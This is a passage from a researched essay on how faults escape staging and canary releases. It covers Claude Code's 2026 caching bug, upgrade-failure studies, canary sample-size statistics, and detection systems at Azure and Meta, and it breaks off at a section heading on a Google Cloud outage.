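Missing data usually breaks the first condition, as when the test orders contain no vouchers. Running the same software in staging as in production does not solve this. *Why You Should Be Testing in Production and The Best Practices*, by Flagsmith, which sells feature-flag software, describes a 44-minute outage in 2021. The code had passed in a staging environment that had the same technology as production but different data. Even when the code does run, invented data can give misleading results. Goldfuss warns that a load test with too few fake customers may write to the same database row repeatedly, which is very different from inserting many rows.

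Traffic differs in timing as well as volume. In May 2019, the software company Honeycomb upgraded the operating system on its servers after trying the upgrade in staging and on internal servers, co-founder Charity Majors writes in Increment's *I test in prod* (2019). In production, scheduled jobs started on the hour while new storage servers were still copying their data, and the copying failed. The team had tested server start-up in only 50 of the 60 minutes of an hour. Even ten test runs at random times would have had a (5/6)^10, or about 16 percent, chance of all missing the other ten minutes.

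Faulty code can appear to work in staging when a stand-in replaces an outside service, because the stand-in accepts whatever its builder expected the service to accept. The payment company that rejects fractions of a cent is one example. *Your Staging Environment Is Lying to You* (2019) describes another, in which a payment sandbox returned amounts as integers while the live service returned them as strings, a difference discovered within 40 minutes of release. If a coding agent writes both the payment code and the stand-in, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, just as it can with code and tests.

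### Configuration and experiments: Anthropic's caching bug

Two environments can run the same code with different settings, permissions or installed libraries. One practitioner interviewed for *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments* (2025) mentions a dependency that existed in development but not in production, or the reverse. Faulty code may then pass its tests and fail only in production. Monitoring settings can also differ, so a failure in staging may go unnoticed. A speaker in a talk hosted by IT Revolution says that alert thresholds in staging differ from those in production and that some alerts never go off in staging.

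Experiments are a less obvious difference. Companies often switch features on only for some users or their own staff, so the people testing a release may be using a different product from the customers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives this as part of the reason the company took so long to find a fault in Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which lets the model look up why it made an edit. It also caches the conversation to make the next request cheaper, but the cache expires when the user is inactive. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Since the cache would already have expired, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the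 rest of the session. The model continued with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests of individual functions, end-to-end tests of the whole program, automated verification and use by staff. Part of the reason is that the fault appeared only after an hour's pause, and few automated tests wait that long. But even a test that waited would have passed if it checked only the first reply after the pause, because the correct version also deletes the old reasoning at that point. The faulty version differs only from the next turn onwards, when it keeps deleting reasoning. A tester could shorten the hour to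 a second and then send several messages, but would first have to suspect that the deletion might repeat.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Two other changes, a lower default for how long the model reasons and a limit on the length of its answers, reduced quality for different users at different times. Together with the bug, they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release.

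Anthropic tested the limit on answer length for weeks before release and saw no decline in the evaluations it had chosen. When engineers later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop, and they withdrew the change. Even a perfect copy of production would not have caught the problem without that evaluation.

Anthropic also re-examined the pull requests that had introduced the caching bug, using its Code Review tool. When given the repositories needed for complete context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The bug involved interactions between Claude Code, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only part of the code could easily miss it. The result is encouraging for automated review, but it covers one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company does not report how many false alarms the tool would raise. Neither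 Anthropic nor OpenAI says that an AI system wrote its faulty change.

### Old versions and accumulated state

In a rolling upgrade, machines switch to the new version of a program one after another, so the old and new versions exchange messages for a while. In a full-stop upgrade, all the machines switch together, but the new version must still read the data that the old one stored. If a team installs staging from scratch for every release, neither situation arises there, so staging doesn't test the code that handles the other version's messages or data.

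Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, examined 123 upgrade failures from the issue trackers of eight widely used systems. Of the 112 failures they could classify as found before or after release, 70 (63 percent) were found after. About two thirds of all 123 failures occurred because two versions used different formats or meanings for the same data. For example, a new version of the cluster manager Mesos required an identifier in every saved checkpoint, but the old version had never written one, so the upgrade crashed every worker machine. In most other cases, the upgrade itself interfered with normal operation. In one, a program using the file system HDFS would wait 30 seconds for a restarting machine, but an upgrade usually takes longer, so the program marked a healthy machine as bad.

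Of these upgrade failures, 67 percent affected all or most users, compared with 24 percent of failures in general in an earlier study. Yet none needed more than three machines to reproduce, and close to 90 percent needed no special timing. Half appeared during an upgrade under an ordinary workload, which the researchers defined as the system's own stress test with default settings. The usual testing frameworks missed these failures because they run only one version at a time. A small staging system can therefore catch many upgrade failures, provided that the team performs the upgrade in it.

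Zhang and colleagues built a tool, DUPTester, that does this automatically with a system's existing tests. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems but reproduced only 5 of the 15 known failures the researchers tried. The existing tests often did not create the inputs or stored data needed to trigger the other 10.

Some upgrade failures occur only after a particular sequence of operations. One Cassandra bug appears only if the last row of a query ends exactly at the boundary of a storage block and someone has deleted the table's last column. After the upgrade, a request for one row returns two. Testers cannot try every possible sequence, because a single upgrade takes tens of seconds or even minutes. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates many sequences of commands on the old version and prioritises those that leave unusual data in a format that the new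 version has changed. It found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Six crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data.

MongoDB, a database company, recommends rebuilding staging and production regularly to remove the small differences that build up over time. Rebuilding staging removes forgotten settings and manual repairs, but it can also wipe out the old records on which an upgrade might fail. A team can avoid this by installing the old version, restoring a realistic set of old data, and then upgrading.

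### Which bugs reach production

Case histories do not show which differences matter most often. The best evidence on that is *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which examined all 112 high-severity incidents caused by software bugs at Microsoft's Azure cloud over about six months of 2018. Such bugs accounted for around 40 percent of incidents. The table below lists the four largest categories. Its last column is an inference from the bug descriptions, not a finding of the study.

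| Kind of bug | Share of the 112 | Typical fault | What staging would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault handling | 31% | The software ignores another component's error or overreacts to it | Deliberate failures of many kinds |
| Data format | 21% | One component changes a format that another still expects | Both components, in the versions that will meet in production |
| Timing | 13% | Two machines change the same data in an unlucky order | Several machines, realistic load and many repetitions |
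| Constants | 7% | A wrong web address or other fixed value | The values used in production |

All but one of the data-format bugs involved more than one process or machine. In one type, a service began returning an error instead of an empty list when it found nothing, which broke the programs that relied on it. The service would have passed its own tests. A staging environment with all those programs running could catch the fault if a script ran a search with no results.

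The Azure figures cover faults that remained after extensive testing. Microsoft already used tools that deliberately caused failures, explored different timings and checked network settings. The researchers say this probably explains why they saw so few configuration errors, which other studies find to be common. A company without such tools would probably see a different mix. Faults in error handling were still the most common, even though Azure could simulate failures during tests.

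*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) suggests that AI services have some of the same weaknesses. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the incidents in the study, bugs that required changes to several services caused 6.3 percent, and poor checks on the data going into a model caused 6.7 percent. In one case, a service accepted a badly formatted data set at upload, and the failure appeared only when another service tried to train a model on it.

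In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 bugs found after release with the same number found before release in the same open-source projects. The escaped bugs were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. In C and C++, they also took longer to fix and needed more complex changes, while in Java the difference was small. A program sorted the bugs by the labels and wording of the reports and by who had filed them, and people who checked 400 of its decisions found 12 mistakes. The study covers open-source releases, most of which probably never pass through a company's staging system, but it gives teams some reason to test an agent's edits to old, frequently changed code more thoroughly than its edits to a new module.

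### Making staging more like production

Copying production data into staging is the most direct way to get realistic records, and some teams do it by hand. But staging is usually less protected than production, and copying the data there may break contracts with customers. Goldfuss advises removing everything private, from passwords to network addresses. However, removing or replacing values can also remove the unusual ones that would have triggered a fault, such as a name with an uncommon character. The shop could keep the structure of its orders, including rare combinations of vouchers and gift cards, and replace only the customers' details.

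Synthetic load consists of artificial requests, which a program can send in any quantity. According to Google, it achieves good code coverage but poor state coverage. Code coverage is the share of the code that runs during a test, and state coverage is the range of conditions it runs in, such as different cache contents and session histories. For example, a script could easily run the line in Claude Code that deletes old reasoning without ever creating a session that sits idle for an hour and then continues for several turns. Google also warns that artificial requests to a billing system might charge real customers' credit cards, and a team that avoids those parts of the code leaves them untested.

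Copied live traffic is more realistic. With traffic teeing, each real request goes to both production and a test system, but users receive only production's response. The team can compare the two systems' responses, as in differential testing. The method becomes risky when the systems keep state, particularly when they share it. If both use the same cache, production may answer a request first and store the result, and the test system then reads that result and seems faster than it is. If both can write to the shop's order database, a customer might receive two parcels for one order.

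*ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that Meta uses to replay recorded requests to new versions of about a thousand services and AI models before release. It can detect an increase in processor use as small as 0.01 percent, which would amount to more than 50 machines on Meta's largest platform of this kind. Meta does not build a complete copy of production, because giving every test its own copy of the social graph, which records the connections between billions of users, would cost too much. Test versions on that platform read live data instead, and a software layer discards anything they try to write to databases and caches. It also blocks most calls to other services unless the code's owner has allowed them.

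The researchers acknowledge that blocking calls creates a new gap, because some code never runs. If the shop did the same, a replayed order would go through the price calculation but would never be saved, so the code that prints a receipt from the saved order would have nothing to read. The owner of a service that keeps state must also load suitable data before the replay. ServiceLab tests performance, so its sensitivity to tiny slowdowns is not evidence that it would detect a wrong price.

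Asking staff to use the public build removes differences in configuration. Anthropic has said that more of its employees will use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers get. This should help with faults that internal features hide, but it might not have exposed the caching bug. The change in how reasoning was displayed also suppressed that bug in the external builds that staff tested. Employees are also unusual users, and the shop's staff, for example, may never try to combine a voucher with a gift card.

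Staging environments can also be crowded. *The EnvDesign Model* (2024) reports that at Azure, several new versions of internal programs enter the staging and canary environments at the same time, which makes faults hard to notice and trace. The paper proposes testing new versions earlier, in dedicated environments with varied machine settings. Coding agents are likely to make the crowding worse if they increase the number of changes and testing capacity doesn't grow to match.

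### Is staging worth its cost?

Charity Majors argues that companies spend too much on preventing faults before release and too little on tools for detecting and surviving them in production. In her view, catching 80 percent of bugs takes 20 percent of the effort, and returns then fall sharply. Honeycomb could have tested its upgrade for longer, but she doubts that would have been a good use of a small company's time. In the description of one of her talks, she makes the stronger claim that time spent in environments other than production is wasted and that replicas teach engineers false assumptions. In her article, she takes the more moderate position that teams should test both before release and in production.

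Others want to replace staging with something cheaper. Signadot sells a system that starts only the changed service in isolation and sends it marked test requests, while using the stable versions already running for every other component. This avoids queues for a shared staging system and lets tests use real dependencies. But test requests that can write to live data carry the same risks as copied traffic, and Signadot has an obvious commercial interest in replacing staging.

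Defenders of staging reply that critics often have bad staging environments in mind. Goldfuss says that old hardware, neglected code and too little capacity can make staging harmful, and she recommends using the same machines and tools as production, on a proportionate scale. ShiftMag's *Staging environments are costly. Bugs in production are costlier* states its main argument in its title. *Is it time to kill staging?*, by the software company djangsters, argues that many tests thought to require production, including tests of performance and unusual data, can run in staging. It adds that testing safely in production is often more complicated and riskier than maintaining a good copy, but concedes that monitoring belongs in production.

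Neither side offers much data, and Majors' 80 percent is a rule of thumb. The answer depends partly on what a canary would catch anyway. Suppose a typical fault costs the shop 20,000 euros if it reaches every customer, but only 1,000 if a canary with 5 percent of the traffic stops it. If staging catches 50 such faults a year before the canary, it saves 50,000 euros, less than the cost of a staging system at 120,000. But suppose staging also stops one fault a year that would corrupt the customer database and cost 200,000 euros to repair. A small canary would not limit that loss if it used the same database as the rest of the shop. For a company that handles payments or stores other people's records, preventing a few such faults could be enough to justify staging.

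Coding agents change this calculation, because Majors' argument rests largely on the scarcity of engineers' time. An agent could write test orders, keep stand-ins up to date and rehearse upgrades from old data at a much lower cost. The machines would still cost the same, and someone other than the agent would have to check that its test orders resemble real customers' orders.

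## Canary releases and the statistics behind them

Most of the differences between staging and production disappear when the shop's new discount code receives its first real orders, because the canary runs on live data, with the real payment company and the settings customers have. The remaining difficulty is telling a fault from ordinary variation, since some requests fail every day even when the code is sound. A canary is a small statistical experiment, and its size, length and measurements determine which faults it can detect.

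### Setting up the comparison

The team first decides who gets the new version. If the shop chose only customers in one country, any difference between the groups might come from the country and not the code, so a random sample is safer. Assigning each customer to one version is also better than assigning each request separately. Google's engineers point out that a response from the canary can change the same client's next request, which may land in the control group. In the shop, the new version might put a wrong price in a basket and the old version might then reject the basket at checkout, so the error would count against the old version.

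Machines also differ, so a canary on slow servers looks slow whatever code it runs, and a newly started program often behaves differently from one that has been running for a week. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, explains how CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, deals with this by using three groups. The canary group runs the new code on newly started instances (running copies of the program). A baseline group runs the old code, also on newly started instances, and the main group keeps running as before. The company compares the canary with the baseline, so any effects of starting up appear in both.

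The team then has to count its measurements separately for each group. In Google's example of a 20 percent failure rate on 5 percent of the traffic, suppose the old version fails 0.1 percent of its requests. The failure rate of the whole service is then

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%.

An engineer watching a graph of the whole service would see a rise to about 1 percent, which could have many causes. Split by version, the same data show 20 percent for the canary and 0.1 percent for the old version. The period each measurement covers also matters. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the team looks at errors per hour, the count includes the 30 minutes before the canary began, and an unrelated problem during that time can make a good release look bad.

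Some teams have no control group because they replace the old version completely and compare the service before and after. Google's engineers consider this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for example, the team may be comparing a working day with a weekend. If the shop released its discount just before the evening rush, response times would rise whether or not the new code was slower. A control group running at the same time would slow down too, so comparing the two groups would largely remove the effect of the rush.

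Comparing a canary with a control group cannot reveal damage that affects both. If the new code overloads a database that both groups use, both slow down and the difference between them stays small. Google's engineers therefore also recommend absolute limits, such as a minimum share of successful requests.

Finally, the team or its software decides whether to proceed or roll back. CloudKitchens waits longer before approving a release than before reversing one. At first, any failed check triggered a rollback, so unreliable metrics caused many unnecessary rollbacks. The company now sorts its checks into three classes. A failed critical check reverses the release at once, a failed warning check alerts an engineer, and a failed debug check only leaves a record. A new check must prove reliable in the lower classes before it can stop a release.

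### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose the canary has served n requests and none has failed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean requests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If the shop handles 100 requests a second, that rate would cause almost 26,000 failures a day after a full release.

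Rare faults may not occur in the canary at all. The chance that a fault affecting one request in 100,000 shows up at least once among 10,000 canary requests is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 percent. After a full release, the same fault would hit about 86 requests a day. The canary would need about 300,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of meeting it once. And meeting it once may not be enough. With a normal failure rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 requests produce about ten failures anyway, and nobody is likely to notice an eleventh.

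To detect a rise in the failure rate from p0 in the old version to p1 in the new one, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

requests. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of healthy releases, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The expression in square brackets represents the noise. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many requests. The table shows what this means for a canary that receives 5 of the shop's 100 requests a second.

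| Rise in failure rate | Requests per group | Time for the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 20% | About 30 | 6 seconds |
| 0.1% to 1% | About 1,100 | 3.5 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 | 78 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | About 1.6 million | 3.8 days |

The formula is only a rough guide for samples as small as the one in the first row. Even so, a canary detects a badly broken release almost immediately, while most canaries end before they can detect a slight deterioration.

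Two of the formula's assumptions often fail. The first is that the canary and control groups are the same size. If the control group receives the other 95 percent of traffic, it gives a much more precise estimate of the old failure rate, and the canary needs only about 16,000 requests to detect the doubling in the third row. The second is that requests are independent. If each customer makes 20 requests and a fault breaks either all of them or none, 23,500 requests provide little more information than 1,175 independent requests would.

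Detecting a doubled failure rate takes roughly the same number of canary requests whether they arrive in one hour or five, so with a smaller canary the team finds the fault later, after about the same number of requests have failed. A smaller canary helps mainly when a fault is obvious and most of the delay is in responding to it. In an example from CloudKitchens, customers place 1,000 orders a minute and a rollback takes three minutes. A faulty canary with 5 percent of the traffic would then affect up to 150 orders, and one with 1 percent would affect up to 30.

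The choice of metric can matter more than the size of the canary. Suppose the double discount affects 5 percent of the shop's orders and costs 20 euros each time, so that the average order falls by 1 euro. For an average, the formula becomes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the order values and δ is the change to be detected. With a standard deviation of 80 euros, each group would need about 100,000 orders, which could take a 5 percent canary weeks or months to collect. If separate code recalculated the discount on every order, a single affected order would expose the fault.

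Adding metrics also adds false alarms. If a team tests 12 independent metrics, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm in 46 percent of healthy releases (1 − 0.95^12). The team can bring the overall rate back to about 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence for each metric, but then it needs about 75 percent more requests.

Checking the same metric repeatedly causes a similar problem, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the alarm threshold. Sequential methods use wider margins so that the false-alarm rate stays within its chosen limit however often the team checks. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) applies such a method to a real canary test that randomly split devices equally between the old and new versions and counted out-of-memory errors. A memory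 leak can crash one device within minutes and another after hours, so the method has to allow for results that have not arrived yet.

Services with little traffic need tests that work on small numbers. Dauginis and Chen report better results for proportions after adding Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a given split of errors is by chance. If two equal groups run equally reliable versions and produce six errors between them, the chance that all six fall in the canary is 1 in 64.

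### Finding the rollout behind a fault

A large company has to find out which of many simultaneous changes caused a fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitored rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which carried out more than 300 a day. About 45 percent of the clusters received more than one deployment a day, and hardware and networks also failed for reasons unrelated to the deployments. The results date from 2018 and early 2019, but few later systems have such a detailed public description.

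Gandalf ran two analyses of the same data. The fast one used faults from the hour before and the hour after a deployment on each machine and reached a decision in about five minutes. Most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within the first hour after deployment. The slow analysis ran hourly on 30 days of data and took about three hours to reach a decision. It covered faults that the fast one could not detect, including one that Gandalf detected more than 32 hours after deployment. That fault caused no sudden spike and affected only a few machines at a time.

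Both analyses had to link faults to rollouts, which Gandalf did in several steps.

1. It grouped error messages into types, after removing details such as machine names. It then forecast the normal count of each type and flagged a count more than four standard deviations away from the forecast.
2. Each fault counted as a vote for every rollout that had reached the same machine before it, and as a vote against every rollout that reached the machine afterwards. A fault that was already common before a rollout therefore collected votes on both sides. Faults soon after a rollout had the most weight.
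3. Gandalf compared locations by calculating what share of the machines with the fault had shown it during a given rollout. It dropped the rollout as a suspect if the share was below 80 percent.
4. It gradually reduced the weight of old rollouts, so that a new fault with a familiar error message would not lead back to a release from weeks earlier.
5. A classifier trained on past cases decided whether the fault affected enough machines, clusters and customers to justify stopping the rollout.

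Suppose 100 machines start to crash with the same error, 90 during the rollout of a network update and 40 during the rollout of a disk update. The network update remains a possible cause, but the disk update is ruled out because it coincided with too few of the crashes. Timing alone might not have distinguished the two updates, since both arrived shortly before the crashes. Li and colleagues found that comparing locations and giving less weight to old rollouts did the most to keep updates from being wrongly blamed.

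Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in data-plane rollouts, which change the software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4 percent. Li and colleagues also report a recall of 100 percent. Recall normally means the share of all bad rollouts that a system catches, but here it means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. A bad rollout that did less damage, or damage that nobody noticed, would not lower this figure.

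The results for the control plane, which manages the cloud, need a similar correction. Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments and raised 39 alarms. Two were false, and it missed two real problems. If each alarm concerned one deployment, Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 bad deployments, a recall of about 95 percent. The paper reports 99.8 percent, which matches the share of approved deployments that were sound. Both figures are good, but the difference matters to a team estimating how many harmful changes will get through.

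Correct alarms did not always stop a release. Gandalf once blocked an update in the canary regions because of failures in another component. The team behind the update said it had not caused the failures, and the release manager overrode the block. The team investigated only after Gandalf blocked the update again at the next stage, and it then found the fault in its own code.

Gandalf could also attribute a fault to the wrong update. One update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. The fault appeared when a later operating-system update used that folder, and Gandalf attributed it to the operating-system update.

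### What newer systems can detect

Comparing a new version with a control group is still the standard method. *FIRE* (2026) describes four canary systems, including Gandalf, that compare a new version with a baseline during a limited rollout. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a system that does the same with statistical thresholds. The system also records each check's precision and recall in a catalogue, where the check's owner can see how well it works.

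Azure later built Aegis to trace control-plane faults across components. *Aegis*, by Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, reports precision and recall of about 80 percent on more than 700 deployments in early 2022. The system missed some bad rollouts because their effects appeared in a signal that the experiment did not include. Its precision and recall are lower than Gandalf's, but the researchers did not compare the two systems because the systems cover different things. Aegis also had much less data than Gandalf had on the data plane, since a control-plane change reaches dozens of regions and a data-plane change can reach millions of machines.

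CloudKitchens says its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82 percent more than in the previous quarter, although the number of canary releases rose by only 28 percent. The company attributes the gain to better checks and finer control of traffic. Dauginis and Chen do not say how many rollbacks were mistaken, and a language model did much of the work of telling mistaken rollbacks from correct ones. Before it had canaries, the company released to its three regions in turn, waiting 60 minutes between them. Many bad releases still reached the third region because nobody had noticed the problem in the first two.

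Meta's FBDetect looks for much smaller effects, and it does so without a control group. It monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from live services, such as processor use, response time and error rates, and looks for lasting changes after a code or configuration change. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FBDetect*, report that it can find an increase in processor use of 0.005 percentage points. At Meta's scale, even increases that small waste servers. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is proportional to

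√(σ² / n),

where σ² is the variance of the measurements and n is their number. This is the same relationship as in the canary formulas, rearranged to give the detectable difference for a fixed sample.

Meta has many servers, but more samples alone would not have been enough, so FBDetect also reduces the variance by measuring each subroutine (a small named part of a program) separately. If a subroutine uses 0.1 percent of the processor time, an increase of 0.005 percentage points raises its own use by 5 percent, which is much easier to detect. Without this and related steps, Meta would need 100 to 10,000 times as long to collect enough data.

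FBDetect compares measurements over time, so it has to deal with the disturbances that make before/after comparisons unreliable. In one month on Meta's platform for PHP code, it found 3.96 million apparent short-term changes and discarded 99.7 percent of them because they went away by themselves. It also removed daily and weekly patterns, merged duplicates and recognised cases where programmers had only moved work from one subroutine to another.

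Developers received 217 reports that month. They confirmed 49 as real and marked 21 as false alarms, so about 70 percent of the reports they judged were correct. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether they were real, and did not act on the remaining 24, so the accuracy of most reports is unknown. FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and the real cause was among its top three suggestions for 71 of them.

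FBDetect needs time to reach this sensitivity. To find the smallest changes on the PHP platform, it analyses four hours of data and then waits another six to see whether the change lasts. For a billing service on only 16 servers, it takes a full day for each step and can detect changes of 0.5 points. In *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) call FBDetect a last line of defence behind the company's pre-release tests. By the time it raises an alarm, the change may already be running everywhere, which is acceptable for a small waste of processor time but not for a fault that corrupts orders.

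Detection also depends on developers connecting the right metric and responding to the alarm. The PHP platform had four performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect had reported two of them, but developers did not act in time. It missed a third because a developer had not connected the relevant metric to it. The fourth did not come from a code or configuration change.

### Harm that the usual metrics do not measure

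Error rates and response times show whether a service answers, but a harmful change can leave both unchanged. Google's engineers note that their analysis of canary risk covers availability but not incidents such as data leaks. The table below gives examples of harmful changes that error rates and response times can miss. The last two rows come from CloudKitchens, and the others apply the same reasoning to the shop.

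| Harmful change | What errors and speed show | A measurement that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The discount is applied twice | Nothing | A separate calculation of each price |
| A receipt page displays another customer's address | Nothing | A check that the address belongs to the logged-in customer |
| An administration page no longer asks for a password | Nothing, or fewer refused requests | A regular test login that should fail |
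| The new version lacks an important function | Nothing, since the canary has no matching metric to compare | The number of completed purchases from start to finish |
| The new version changes a data format that the old version cannot read | More errors in the control group, so the canary looks healthier | Failures in both groups, followed from start to finish |

A security hole is particularly hard to detect because nothing goes wrong until an attacker finds it. Removing a permission check can even improve the metrics, since the service rejects fewer requests. Keeping the canary small also does less to limit the damage. A price error affects only the orders that pass through the new version, but an attacker who gets in through the canary may be able to copy every customer's records.

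*How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, examines 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams and indicates how often missing measurements hinder detection. In slides of the same name, Satarin (2023) reports that detection worked in 52 percent of the incidents. In 8.6 percent there was no monitor for the problem, in another 8.6 percent the service did not collect the necessary data, and in 10.5 percent the monitor had a bug. A further 4.6 percent were impossible to detect with the monitoring in place at the time.

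Code bugs caused 27 percent of all the incidents but 70 percent of those without a monitor. The researchers conclude that faults from code changes are inherently difficult to monitor and that teams should improve their tests instead of relying on monitoring. The pattern is plausible, but only 13 of the 152 incidents (8.6 percent) had no monitor, so the 70 percent represents about nine cases. The study also left out about 35 percent of incidents because their postmortems were incomplete. It covers monitoring in general, not canaries, although canaries often use the same metrics. CloudKitchens, for instance, built its canary checks from the metrics its engineers already used for everyday monitoring.

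*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined 579 repairs that followed late or missed detections at Microsoft in 2022. About 40 percent of the cases had no suitable monitor, and in 18 percent the underlying data were missing or inadequate. Of the new monitors that teams added, 45 percent checked behaviour specific to one service, while 29 percent checked general health, such as availability and response time. A standard set of canary metrics would probably lack most of the service-specific checks.

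Across the 306 services in the study, monitors detected 96.7 percent of incidents, so such gaps affected a small minority. But 27 percent of the incidents with missed or late detection led to outages, and incidents reported by customers took on average 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors.

Coding agents could write many of the missing checks with little effort, but those checks can contain the agents' misunderstandings, just as their tests can. Someone who knows what the change is supposed to do would still have to decide what the canary should measure.

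### More releases, shorter canaries

Release volume limits how long each canary can run. A team that releases 20 times a day and runs one canary at a time can give each at most 72 minutes, and only if it also runs canaries through the night, when there is less traffic. Google's engineers warn that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run when traffic is low is likely to miss them.

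Coding agents are increasing the number of changes. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports that pull requests became 76 percent more frequent, and that most of them are written by a developer working with an AI agent. Powell and Schmitt (2026) of CircleCI, which sells build and test automation, found that average daily runs of automated build and release workflows rose 59 percent in a year, with almost all the growth at the most active teams. Neither figure counts releases, and Powell and Schmitt say that fewer teams now turn this activity into software that reaches customers.

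If releases did rise in step with the code, canaries would become much less sensitive. The next table applies the sample-size formula to the shop, whose canary receives 5 requests a second all day and whose normal failure rate is 0.1 percent. The third row assumes a 76 percent rise from 20 releases a day. The fourth assumes an eightfold rise, matching the growth in the daily code output of Anthropic's engineers since 2024.

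| Releases a day | Longest possible canary | Requests in the canary | Lowest failure rate it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 288 minutes | 86,400 | 0.15% |
| 20 | 72 minutes | 21,600 | 0.21% |
| 35 | 41 minutes | 12,300 | 0.25% |
| 160 | 9 minutes | 2,700 | 0.53% |

Even the shortest of these canaries would catch a release that fails 20 percent of its requests, but the shop loses the ability to detect moderate faults and any that take more than a few minutes to develop.

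A team can avoid short canaries by putting several changes into each release. But if 2 percent of changes are faulty, a release with eight changes has about a 15 percent chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98^8). Rolling back a faulty release also removes its good changes, and somebody has to find the bad one. Google's engineers recommend small releases partly for this reason.

The alternative is to run canaries at the same time. Google's engineers strongly advise against this because people lose track of the state of the system and one canary can distort the results of another. At Azure's rate of 300 rollouts a day, an average of 12 or 13 begin every hour. Yan and colleagues observe that some change almost always precedes a spike in faults, so timing alone is weak evidence of the cause. They also found that Azure's canary environment had more than twice as many deployments in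 progress as production, which makes it hardest to trace a fault to the change that caused it at the stage where catching the fault would prevent the most harm.

Raising the traffic in many small steps can make a fault harder to trace if the canary misses it. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* argues that a sudden release leaves a sharp jump in a graph, which engineers can match to a time. With a slow increase from 1 percent to 5 percent and beyond, the damage appears gradually, and the effects of several such increases at once are difficult to separate. The article argues for releasing to one region after another instead, because most monitoring tools can already show each region separately. It gives no data on how often gradual rollouts cause this difficulty.

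Feature flags offer a partial solution. The shop could put each change behind its own flag and assign customers to every flag independently and at random. Customers with a given flag on and customers with it off would then be about equally likely to have any other change. A fault in another change would raise both groups' failure rates about equally and mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. The method fails if two changes break only in combination, or if one change overloads a database that everybody uses. It also exposes more customers to changes still under test. With ten flags, each on for 5 percent of customers, about 40 percent would have at least one such change.

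## Latent bugs that wait for a trigger

A canary tests only the code that its traffic runs. Suppose the shop releases its discount rule in June and issues its first vouchers in November. The canary looks healthy, the rollout moves from country to country, and the shop prices every order correctly for five months. Then the marketing department uploads the voucher list. Every server reads the same list, so the double discount starts in all countries within seconds, even though the shop released the code gradually.

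Five months of orders without a wrong price give the shop no evidence about lines that never ran. The 3/n bound on the failure rate applies to each path through the code separately, and n counts only the requests that took that path. If a share q of N requests took it, the bound is 3/(qN). With a million orders, of which one in 10,000 has a voucher, the shop can conclude only that the voucher path fails less than 3 percent of the time. If no order has a voucher, the shop can't bound the failure rate, because the record would be clean even if the voucher path always failed.

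An outage of this kind needs two releases, one that delivers the faulty code and a later one that triggers it. The second is often a change to data or configuration, which many companies deploy everywhere at once. None of the companies below attributes its faulty code to a coding agent, but an agent's code could fail in the same way.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

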